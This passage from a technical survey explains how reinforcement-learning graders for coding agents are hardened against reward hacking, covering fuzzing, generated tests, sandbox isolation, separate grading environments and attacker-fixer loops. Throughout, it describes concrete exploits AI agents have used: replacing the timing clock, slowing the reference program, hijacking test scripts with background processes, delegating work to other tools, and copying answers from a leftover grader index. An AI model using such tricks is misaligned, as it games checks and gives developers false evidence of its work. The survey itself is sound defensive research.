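| `[3, 1, 2, 1]` | Repeated a number | Outputs match, but a loop runs more times, so the input joins the pool |
| `[3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8]` | Inserted five numbers, one at a time | Outputs match, but the pivot code runs for the first time, so the input joins the pool |
| `[3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 3]` | Repeated the first number | The submission returns only one 3 |

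If the fuzzer chooses evenly among the four mutations and the nine numbers, each mutation of the third list has at least a 1 in 36 chance of exposing the fault. The earlier generator that drew 30 numbers from a range of a billion would produce a repeat in about one of every 2.3 million lists.

Coverage helped by preserving longer lists until one reached the pivot code. It did not indicate that repeated numbers mattered, because the code that should handle them is missing. The fuzzer found the fault because its designer had included "repeat a number" among the mutations.

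### Eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this approach to measure how much wrong code a small test set lets through. They used HumanEval, then a standard benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. For each task, they gave ChatGPT the reference solution and had it write about 30 awkward inputs. Their tool, EvalPlus, then mutated those inputs for up to an hour to make about 1,000 more, keeping every valid mutant in the pool without using coverage as feedback. They wrote explicit input rules for 83 of the tasks to discard invalid inputs.

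The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. Pass rates dropped for almost all of the 26 models tested.

The researchers also found faults in 18 of the benchmark's own reference solutions. One of them, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets.

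Running 764 tests on every rollout is expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for small subsets that catch nearly as much. They compared several ways of choosing tests to add to the originals:

| Tests kept | Tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run the same branches of code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same artificial bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
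| Enough to catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | 764 | 76.2% |

Fewer than five extra tests per task exposed most of the wrong solutions when the researchers chose tests that catch mistakes models really make. Choosing tests by code coverage worked least well because, as in the sorting example, a test can run every line of a program without triggering its fault.

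### Tests built from wrong solutions

Later work generates tests for use as rewards. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) produces inputs, expected outputs and, when several answers are valid, a function to judge them. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), generated tests may cover too little, so wrong programs pass, or they may break the problem's constraints, so a correct program can fail. For example, a test might break the constraints by giving `sort_numbers` a list of words.

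*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly correct programs, which pass some of a problem's existing tests but not all. A model writes inputs on which the reference solution succeeds and at least one of these programs fails. The researchers then remove invalid tests and group the rest by which programs they catch, so the final set covers different mistakes. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after training with about 200 such tests per problem, versus 65.4% with the tests from *CodeContests+*. About half a point of the gain came from a change to the reward formula.

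Their method leaves out wrong programs that already pass every test, even though these programs receive full reward. *SWE-ABS* (2026) targets such programs in bug-fixing tasks. It generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

A new test can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had two families of language models look for false positives, which are wrong patches that passed SWE-Gym's tests. The researchers turned the confirmed counterexamples into 493 tests on 143 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference fix and every patch that the models had not labelled a false positive. Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches labelled false positives without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12, so some of the new tests may reject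 acceptable work.

Comparing many solutions reduces dependence on a single reference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten input generators for each contest problem and kept a test only if human solutions agreed on its output. A disagreement could mean an invalid test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem, so they filtered all three, and only 2,723 of 12,275 problems remained. A developer with no trusted solution can still search for an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to do this. If the problem has one right answer, different outputs prove that at least one program is wrong, but not which one.

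Stronger tests don't always produce a much better model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 tests per task that EvalPlus generated. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, yet after 400 steps the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

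Under written rules, Zhang classed 48% of the false passes as genuinely wrong code. But the false passes looked like ordinary mistakes rather than cheating, because the untrained model already made them and their share didn't grow during training. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can tolerate being rewarded for some of its existing mistakes for 400 steps. It is much weaker evidence about a policy that discovers a cheat far easier than the task, because training would then tend to increase the cheat's share. The larger gain for Qwen3-32B could come from its size, the harder problems or the choice of tests, since the two experiments differ in all three.

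### Varied inputs for graphics-chip programs

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the KernelBench figures given earlier, in which the average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when flawed tasks were excluded. The researchers found many of the flaws by varying the input and checking whether the answer changed. They excluded a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, or if changing the random seed hardly affected the output.

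Softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. One excluded task applied it to a single number, so the result was always 1. A program that wrote 1 at that step appeared to run 124 times faster than the reference, and no test input could have shown it to be wrong. But most of the excluded tasks had outputs that varied normally, and the researchers removed them because a language model judged the reference program inefficient. A large speedup over a slow reference can be legitimate, so the fall in the average overstates the effect of cheating.

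Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, accepts a program only if it is correct across several input sizes, weight initialization methods, and random seeds. For instance, it tests one basic network layer with both 128 and 4,096 input features. These settings come from a fixed list, so a policy could still anticipate them, as with KernelBench-Verified.

### Giving the grader worthless submissions

A grader is also a program, and its input is a submission. To fuzz it, a developer generates submissions and looks for worthless ones that earn reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) identifies these with a second, stricter grader. Any submission that passes the first grader and fails the second reveals a weakness in the first.

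One example is a mathematics grader that accepts the first number in a response. If the right answer is 12, the response "I tried 12 methods and got 5" earns full reward. Another grader treats printed text as evidence that a program works. In small controlled experiments, simple search reliably found such weaknesses. Outside an experiment, a developer who had a stricter grader would usually train with it, unless it was too slow.

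It is easier to test a grader with submissions that are worthless by construction, such as an empty file or a program that gives the same answer to everything. Zarov and colleagues fixed 16 environments in which trivial answers earned too much, including the graphics driver that got about 80% of its score by always reporting failure. Another task asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers can run. Printing "error" for every program scored 28.74, about three quarters of what the best honest attempt earned. Of the 225 sessions, 53 finished with precisely this score. A large cluster at one score is a warning sign, because honest attempts rarely fail in exactly the same way.

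Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the interpreter. Six are honest but crash and score 0, and two print "error" and score 28.74. The average is 7.2, so the update reinforces printing "error" with a weight of +21.6 and discourages the honest attempts. The policy can get stuck printing "error", because a partly working interpreter earns a positive weight only if it beats the average, which approaches 28.74 as more attempts print "error".

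Scoring with Youden's J, the chance-corrected index introduced earlier, removes this advantage. Suppose a graphics driver faces 100 shaders, of which 93 should fail to compile:

| Driver | Valid shaders accepted | Invalid shaders rejected | Share of all cases right | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports failure | 0 of 7 | 93 of 93 | 93% | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Partly works | 5 of 7 | 74 of 93 | 79% | 0.71 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.51 |

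The useless driver wins under the ordinary score, but its J is 0. Any submission that ignores its input also has an expected J of 0. If it accepts each shader with probability q, then on average it accepts a share q of the valid shaders and rejects a share 1 − q of the invalid ones, so its expected J is q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0.

With only seven valid shaders, a coin-flipper's J typically lands about 0.2 above or below zero by chance. These errors cancel over many attempts only if the grader keeps negative scores. If it raises them to zero, the coin-flipper averages about 0.08. Adding valid shaders would make the score less noisy.

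J applies only to yes-or-no answers, so Zarov and colleagues used other corrections elsewhere. One pays for easy cases in proportion to success on the hard ones. The driver that always fails then earns nothing for the 93 invalid shaders, because it compiles none of the valid ones. Another sets the zero of the scale at the trivial score. For the interpreter, a raw score s would become

(s − 28.74) / (38.3 − 28.74)

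where 38.3 is approximately the best honest score. Printing "error" now earns 0, and a raw score of 33.5 earns about half.

Their general rule is that every trivial submission should score approximately zero, and they enforce it by automatically testing programs that always pass, always fail, return nothing or give a constant answer. These tests also have to include trivial answers that depend on the input, because a constant answer would not have exposed the weakness in one chemistry task. The task asked which starting materials would produce a given molecule, and its grader measured how similar the proposed materials were to the true ones. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged 0.37 to 0.59.

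hinanohart (2026), in *envfuzz*, packages such checks as a tool that blocks the release of an environment if a worthless policy earns too much. It correctly sorted 12 artificial environments into seven that a policy could game and five that it couldn't. The developer designed those environments around the tool's four classes of attack, so the perfect result says little about its performance on real ones. The tool's documentation calls it a "falsifier" rather than a "prover of safety", since a clean result means only that nothing in its catalogue worked.

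Youden's J can also describe the grader. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as the share of correct solutions that earn reward minus the share of wrong solutions that do. When J is positive, correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones and training drives out the wrong ones, though grader errors slow this down. When J is negative, training makes the policy worse. The paper tested this on programming tasks by adding artificial errors to the rewards.

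Averages can hide a serious exploit, however. A grader that rewards 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones has a high J of 0.85. But if one exploit always passes, J calculated against that exploit alone is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training favours the exploit. When fuzzing a grader, finding a single reliable exploit is therefore more useful than measuring how often the grader accepts wrong work in general.

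### What a clean run proves

Suppose a submission passes n random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the earlier formula for aⁿ with a = 1 − p. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the submission fails on at most about 0.3% of inputs.

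The bound holds only if the tests are independent and drawn in the same way as the inputs that will matter later. The faulty function with the pivot would almost certainly pass tests on 1,000 lists from the billion-number generator, but it fails on at least a quarter of lists of 30 exam marks drawn uniformly from 0 to 100.

Mutation also breaks the independence assumption, since each input is a modified copy of an earlier one. Fuzzing is often better than random testing at finding faults, but the 3/n bound doesn't apply to 1,000 mutated inputs that reveal no fault. A developer who wants both the fault-finding and the bound can fuzz first and then run a separate batch of independent random tests.

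The confidence level also applies to only one submission, and training involves many. If 10,000 submissions each have a failure rate of 0.3%, about 500 of them will pass all 1,000 tests, and training will reinforce them.

A grader requires many more trials. If a developer generates 10,000 worthless submissions and none earns reward, up to 0.03% of such submissions could still succeed, or 300 in a million rollouts if the policy produced submissions the same way. To bring that limit below one success per training run, the developer would need about three times as many trials as the run has rollouts, all without a success.

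More computing power helps less than one might expect. If fault i appears on a share pᵢ of inputs, the expected number of faults found after n random inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A fault that affects one input in 1,000 takes about 1,000 tests to find, and one that affects one in 10,000 takes about 10,000. Once a developer has fixed the common faults, only rare ones remain, so each new one takes more tests to find than the last. Böhme and Falk studied almost 300 programs with two widely used fuzzers and found that doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But to find more bugs in the same time, they had to multiply the number of machines for each additional bug. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timing of their runs and ignored the overhead of coordinating them, so real fuzzing would need more time or machines.

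This also limits an attacker. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its fuzzing a hundredfold, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. By their estimate, an attacker with twice as many machines as Google used would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. But they assume that the attacker runs the same fuzzer, whereas a policy can read the task description and guess what the grader checks, and training makes whatever worked more likely. The agent that replaced `xrandr` with a script printing three screen sizes used an exploit that was easy to think of from the task description but that random mutation would almost never produce.

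## Keeping the grader out of the model's reach

Hidden tests, randomized inputs and fuzzing all depend on the grader running as written. A policy that can change what the grader reads, runs or reports can earn full reward whatever the tests contain.

For example, the grader in KernelBench, the benchmark of graphics-chip programs described earlier, times a submission by reading a clock before and after running it and subtracting. Zhong and colleagues point out that this clock is an ordinary Python function, which a submission can replace with one that always returns zero. Suppose the submission is an unimproved copy of the reference program and both take 10 milliseconds. The true speedup is 10 / 10 = 1, but with the altered clock the submission appears to take no time, so the measured speedup is infinite. Hiding or randomizing the tests doesn't help, because the submission gives the right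 answer to every test.

Even when the clock is protected, a submission can gain by slowing down the reference program, because speedup is a ratio. One submission added work to the reference before each timed run, and the grader reported a speedup of 93,862 times even though the clock was accurate.

### Six layers in KernelBench's grader

Zhong and colleagues used attack agents, models told to find exploits so that developers can close them, to harden this grader. The final version has six layers of defence:

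| Layer | What the grader does | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Runs the reference and the submission in separate processes | The reference program and its timing |
| Saved originals | Stores its own copies of basic functions and data types before loading the submission | The functions that measure and compare results |
| Inspection block | Stops the submission from examining the code that called it | Values the grader holds while it runs |
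| Output type check | Rejects outputs that postpone the calculation until someone reads them | The rule that all the work happens while the clock runs |
| Timing hardening | Waits for every task on the graphics chip to finish, and varies the warm-up runs | The measured time |
| Unpredictable seeds | Draws seeds from a cryptographic generator | The test inputs |

At first, the final grader also rejected every honest solution that two strong models wrote. The inspection block had disabled the standard way of loading custom code, a fault described earlier, which the reference solution did not reveal. The grader also started a new thread for each measurement, which broke programs that set up their own link to the chip's mathematics library on the first run. After the researchers had a model relax these two defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 92% of Claude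 Opus 4.7's, and still rejected all the attacks in their test set.

### Trusting nothing inside the sandbox

Each of KernelBench's layers protects one part of a single grader. General Reasoning needed rules for 147 environments, so Zarov and colleagues start from what the policy can do. In their sandboxes, the policy works as root, the most powerful user on a Linux system. It can't set the clock or interfere with other users' processes, but it can rewrite almost any file, including compilers, system libraries, test inputs and the program that runs its commands.

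They therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They trust only the software that enforces its limits, the server that manages the environment, and outside services such as the network proxy. Four rules follow:

- Reference answers stay on the environment's server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when it grades a submission.
- The server decides whether the policy has altered the tools or the test inputs.
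- The grader checks where a program came from when it builds it, before running it.
- Network rules apply outside the sandbox, where the policy can't edit them.

For the second rule, the server lists the important files during setup and compares that list with a new one at grading time. The lists include each file's change time, which Linux records separately from its modification time. The policy can reset the modification time, but resetting the change time would require control of the system clock, so the comparison still detects a replaced file. The server repeats the comparison after grading, before it gives any credit.

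Programs inside the sandbox produce the list this check relies on, so a policy that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could hide its changes. Zarov and colleagues haven't seen this happen. They log every command and store the log outside the sandbox, where a search would reveal the replacements.

They rejected relying on isolation alone because a restricted process, or "jail", limits what a program can do while it runs, but not what the program contains. The compiler that looked up its answers, for example, could print stored outputs even in a perfect jail. They also rejected building and grading on the environment's server. This would make tampering with the sandbox irrelevant, but it would run the policy's code beside the reference answers, on a machine that every session shares.

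Another rejected idea was to verify the checking tools by comparing a hash of each one with a stored hash. But if the sandbox's own tools compute the hash, an altered tool can report the expected value. Uploading a fresh checker doesn't solve this, because the policy controls the shell that runs it and can restore the clean files during the check.

Even a strict jail can create an exploit. If the grader stopped with an error whenever the jail failed to start, a policy that would otherwise get a low score could break the jail and end the session without a grade. General Reasoning's graders therefore record the failure and continue.

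Other developers avoid some of these problems by restricting what the policy's code can do. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which describes training a model to write programs for graphics chips, used file permissions to stop the model from editing the scripts that checked correctness and measured speed. *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from source, ignoring any binary already in the workspace. It then runs the program as an ordinary user who can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and it ends the agent's remaining processes before computing the reward. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, takes the grade directly from the grader's output because an agent might alter a saved file. One of General Reasoning's test runners, by contrast, read its reward from a file the policy could create. File permissions like these wouldn't stop a policy with root access, which General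 Reasoning's policy had.

### Checking where a program came from

Some of General Reasoning's environments require the policy to build a system from scratch in a given language. A program that secretly passes the work to an existing tool still gives right answers on both hidden and random tests. The company calls this delegation and fixed it in 15 environments.

In the first case, the policy was supposed to write a version of Redis, a widely used data store, in Rust. Instead, its Rust program started a Python program that did the work. A jail should have prevented this, but it didn't work for the root user, and the grader had silently run every submission without it. In another environment, a Go program contained a renamed copy of an existing library. A C compiler got around the rules by producing programs that called gcc, which was possible because those programs ran outside the jail.

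These examples are the reason for the rule about checking at build time. For Rust, the grader first forbids `unsafe` code, which can bypass the compiler's safety checks. The other checks depend on this ban because unsafe code could start another program without leaving the usual trace. The grader then rejects any program that imports functions for starting other programs, and applies the same test to the output of any submitted compiler. It allows only approved libraries and packages, and builds offline in a new folder with a fixed set of tools. The developers also removed every copy of Python from the sandbox, identifying copies by their contents because a policy or a careless developer could have renamed one.

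The checks don't transfer directly to other languages. OCaml has no option that bans unsafe code, and its build files can be programs, so the OCaml grader rejects any build instruction it doesn't recognise. Such rules can also reject legitimate work. General Reasoning fixed 23 environments with a category of problems that included legitimate builds being blocked and results never reaching the policy.

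### Running tests in one place and judging them in another

Moving the grader to a clean machine stops the policy from editing it beforehand, but the grader still has to run the submission. If the tests and the submission run together, the submission can interfere with the tests.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a grading system that separates running a submission from checking its output. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its permitted files into a fresh environment. For the sorting task, a trusted program outside that environment would send in `[3, 1, 2]`, receive the submission's output, and compare it with `[1, 2, 3]`. The expected answer never enters the environment where the submission runs. A submission that took over that environment could send back any output, but it would pass only if it sent back the correctly sorted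 list.

The researchers had AI agents convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. On the same submissions, the new and original graders agreed 98.7% of the time. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written during the conversion, while SplitBench accepted none. The latter result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a converted task had to reject its attacks to enter the collection.

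A separate attack campaign gives better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the grading code but not the expected answers, and it passed without solving the task in 42 of 168 completed attempts. Houlamy and colleagues attribute 33 of these passes to weak tests in the original tasks, five to answers that were already public, one to a conversion error and none to SplitBench's own design. In the other three, the submission faked the requested work. One was supposed to add new statistics to a software library, but instead called another library that already had them. The outputs were correct, as in General Reasoning's delegation cases, so a grader that checks only outputs would accept them.

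SplitBench also can't grade speed targets, because the submission controls the environment where it would measure the time. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, kept KernelBench's speed test by moving the timer into a separate process. For all their tasks, they moved grading to a new sandbox and copied over only the agent's expected output files. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to cheat, and measured the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that the grader rewards:

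| Benchmark | Agent can't read the grader: before → after | Agent can read the grader: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 69.9% → 30.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| SETA (generated command-line tasks) | 90.1% → 62.8% | 98.9% → 95.1% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% → 3.1% | 98.1% → 92.5% |

On KernelBench, separation alone almost eliminated cheating by an agent that had to guess how the grader worked, and honest success rates didn't fall. It did little against an agent that could read the grader's code. A policy in training is somewhere between the two, because it usually can't see the code but receives scores on far more attempts than the three per task in this test.

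Protecting the grader also depends on which files the developer copies from the agent's environment. In one bug-fixing task, Zeng and colleagues at first copied the agent's whole project folder to the new sandbox, so test files written by the agent could replace the real ones. They later copied only the file that needed fixing.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a mathematics task. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, and a separate grader rebuilt the proof from scratch. But the submitted file contained a setting that turned off part of Lean's checking, so the grader gave full reward to an invalid proof.

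Zheng and colleagues traced 419 cheating episodes across 178 tasks and determined which ones each of six common isolation measures would have prevented. For four of their seven types of weakness, including exposed answers and altered tools, a separate grading environment would have prevented the cheating in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Restricting the sandbox's access to the operating system would have prevented only 2%, because few agents had tried to break out of the sandbox.

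None of the six measures helped with weak tests or with graders that "fail open", meaning they award a pass when something goes wrong. When comparing graders, for example, Houlamy and colleagues found five attempts at one task in which the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed.

### How much cheating the measures prevent

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested protection of the grader separately from protection of the answers. The agents trained small machine learning models in a folder that also held the evaluation script and the test data. With no protection, scripted attempts to alter the score or read the test data always succeeded. Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluation code stopped all the tampering but none of the leakage, and blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Using both protections together stopped both kinds of attack.

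The study defined tampering broadly, as any edit to the evaluation code, and ordinary agents did this in about half of their runs on the same tasks. None tried to read the test data. Using the unmodified evaluation code kept those edits from affecting the score, but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. Both language models were small, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Thaman tested a wider set of measures on 13 stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has four families of tasks, each with six steps: preparing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. The instructions never mention cheating or monitoring. As is common in benchmarks, the ordinary environment has checking scripts and leftover information near the files the agent needs.

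In one task, the agent has to search a 50 MB log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight commands. o3 noticed an index left for the grader and copied the answers from it using two commands. In the hardened environment, the index was gone, and o3 searched the log properly.

The hardened environment combines four measures. Strict boundaries keep the grader outside the sandbox, protect its files and reject badly formed output. Reduced file access limits the agent to the inputs for its current step and folders for its own work. Step verification recomputes intermediate results, so the agent can't invent one and continue. The last measure randomizes intermediate outputs by changing file names between tasks or adding a random code that the agent's files must carry from step to step.

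| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | |
| Randomized intermediate outputs only | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification only | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Strict boundaries only | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Hardening the environment barely reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks honestly, with task success falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. Randomizing outputs had a small effect, but this is weak evidence about randomizing test inputs, because randomizing outputs changes names and codes in the agent's working files, not the cases that the grader tests.

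The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but only 6.5% of runs contained an exploit without the measures, so some of the measures must stop the same exploits. If each had stopped its share independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure with all four was 0.8%, which supports using them together.

Thaman counted exploits by applying fixed rules to logs of each run. A manual check found no cheating in 50 runs that the rules had passed, but the rules could overlook a new kind of exploit, so 0.8% is a lower bound. Some of the fall is automatic, since no agent can copy from an index that isn't there. The fall shows that the models had fewer opportunities to cheat and doesn't mean that they had become less willing to.

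The experiment also tested finished models rather than training them in the hardened environment. A policy in training would have many more chances to find the remaining exploits and be rewarded for them.

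## Attack agents and audits: looking for exploits before and during training

A developer can use an attack agent to look for a task's remaining exploits before the policy finds them. The audit by Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, found exploits in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%). It produced 3,632 successful cheats, about 11 per vulnerable task. Many tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, and some tricks, such as reading an unguarded answer file or replacing a system program, worked on many tasks.

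The percentage depends on how one counts. Zeng and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, report the same 3,632 cheats but count 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as vulnerable. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they count 47 of 89 tasks rather than 13. Some tasks appear in more than one benchmark, so the two papers probably treat duplicates differently.

Another automated attacker, BenchJack, scored nearly full marks on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks, according to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). The argument for attacking first is that monitoring may reveal a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. In training, that agent is the policy, and an update may already have reinforced the exploit by the time the flaw is found.

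### Attack, repair and check

Zhong and colleagues repair graders with three agents, in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. An attacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader so that the cheat fails, and a solver does the task honestly to confirm that real work still passes. The solver first gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop the task if all four fail. Each iteration then has three steps:

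1. The attacker makes up to three attempts. After a failure, a model summarises what the attacker tried and why it didn't work, and the next attempt can use that summary.
2. The fixer reads the successful cheat and the grader's code, then edits the tests or the sandbox's set-up. It can't change the task description. If it judges that the attacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the grader alone.
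3. The solver attempts the task under the new grader. If it passes, the loop keeps the change. Otherwise the loop discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends after ten iterations, or sooner if the attacker fails three times in a row.

It has to repeat because closing one exploit often leaves another open. Zeng and colleagues, who use a similar loop, describe a KernelBench task that asks for a faster way to average the numbers in a large array. The attacker and the fixer went through five rounds:

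| What the attacker did | How the fixer responded |
|---|---|
| Overwrote the saved reference outputs with zeros and returned zeros | Copied only the solution file to the grading machine |
| Read the saved reference outputs and returned them | Ran the submission before the reference produced any outputs |
| Changed the reference program while the submission was running | Ran the submission as a restricted user, with the reference out of reach |
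| Gave right answers in the correctness check and zeros during timing | Checked the output of every timed run |
| Calculated the answer once and returned the stored copy in later runs | Supplied a new input for every run |

The attacker then failed three times and the loop stopped. Three failures are weak evidence because, by the same reasoning as for a clean run of random tests, at 95% confidence they rule out only success rates above 63%.

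Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task before making a single repair. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 could still cheat in 83.3% of attempts against the resulting graders when it could read their code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. One bug-fixing task shows why the single repair did worse. The repair added good tests, but they relied on a NumPy comparison function that a submission could replace. The loop introduced the same weakness, but then attacked the repaired grader and fixed the problem. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against the single-repair grader and in none against the loop's final grader.

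### Grader access and shared repairs

A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but Zhong and colleagues let their attacker read it. This partly makes up for using a weaker model and far fewer attempts than in training. An attacker could think of slowing down the reference program just by considering the ratio, without seeing the grader's code. But none of 49 attempts without access found that exploit on that task, while attackers with access found it twice. The instructions discouraged exploits that nobody could plausibly discover without reading the code. After eight iterations, the loop removes access to test the grader against an attacker in the policy's position.

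The fixers also share general repairs through a common repository. Every KernelBench task in the experiment uses the same grader, so a flaw in how it measures time affects all of them, and without sharing, a hundred fixers would each have to solve the same problem. When a new repair arrives, the other tasks' fixers spend an iteration merging it instead of facing an attack, though never two iterations in a row. The first task's final grader had six layers of defence and contained contributions from 13 other tasks, but none from its own fixer.

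### Results on KernelBench

The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer, then tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 15 published exploits, which led to 133 attacks, and also asked it for 49 attacks of its own. The table shows the loop's raw output separately from the version in which a model relaxed the two over-strict defences described in the previous section.

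| Version of the grader | Known exploits that worked | Gemini's own attacks that worked | Honest programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

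Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks also fell from 61% to 0%. The rebound at iteration 5 probably happened because the fixer had relied on the over-strict defences, so relaxing them readmitted the attacks along with the honest programs. Other defences stopped the attacks by iteration 8. A developer can guard against such setbacks by keeping every exploit found and running them all against each new version of the grader.

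The zeros don't rule out reward hacking during training. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version, so the attackers never adapted. They argue that this makes no difference for an attacker who can't see the grader and gets no feedback, which is reasonable, but a policy in training does get feedback. They also counted an attack as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12. A cheat that reported a speedup of 3 when the true speedup was 1 would count as a failure, but training would still reinforce it if honest attempts scored lower.

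### Results on command-line tasks

The loop was much less effective on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where known exploits fell from 50% to 39% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%.

One reason is that these tasks vary more, so fewer repairs carry over. Another is that all eight known exploits, which human researchers devised, take over something the grader depends on. The most successful exploit leaves behind a background process that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with one that awards full reward. It worked 87% of the time before hardening and 73% afterwards.

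Isolating the grader works much better against these exploits than patching it inside a machine the attacker controls. When Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate sandbox, Opus 5's success rate with the same eight exploits fell from 95.4% to 18.3%, and the loop then lowered it to 5.2%. Running the loop without the separate sandbox left it at 82.0%.

Their loop also helped against attacks that Opus 5 devised itself, although it used weaker models to do the hardening. These are its success rates, starting from the separated graders of the previous section:

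| Benchmark | Opus 5 can't read the grader: separated → after the loop | Opus 5 can read the grader: separated → after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 30.1% → 12.1% | 96.1% → 63.1% |
| SETA | 62.8% → 35.1% | 95.1% → 74.2% |
| KernelBench | 3.1% → 0% | 92.5% → 81.1% |

Many weaknesses remain, since an attacker who knows where to look still succeeds most of the time. More iterations would probably remove some of these weaknesses. On Terminal-Bench, going from five iterations to fifteen cut the success rate of attacks with access from 72.9% to 63.1%, but cut the rate for attacks without access only from 13.1% to 12.1%.

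Zhong and colleagues compared versions of their loop to see how much grader access and shared repairs each contribute. The Terminal-Bench baseline differs slightly from the figures above because it pools three runs.

| Attacker in the loop | KernelBench: known exploits | KernelBench: own attacks | Terminal-Bench: known exploits | Terminal-Bench: own attacks | Terminal-Bench: honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
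| No hardening | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| No access, no sharing | 52% | 20% | | | |
| No access, sharing | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Access, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Access and sharing | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, either measure alone provides most of the benefit. On Terminal-Bench, known exploits became less successful only when the attacker could read the grader. Without access, they became slightly more successful, and the increase was larger when a model filtered out honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access never tried to take over the grader's tools, so the fixer left that route open while adding new scripts that an exploit could also hijack. Zeng and colleagues also found that access mattered. When their attacker couldn't read the grader during hardening, Opus 5's final success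 rate with access was 91.2%, compared with 63.1% when the attacker could read it.

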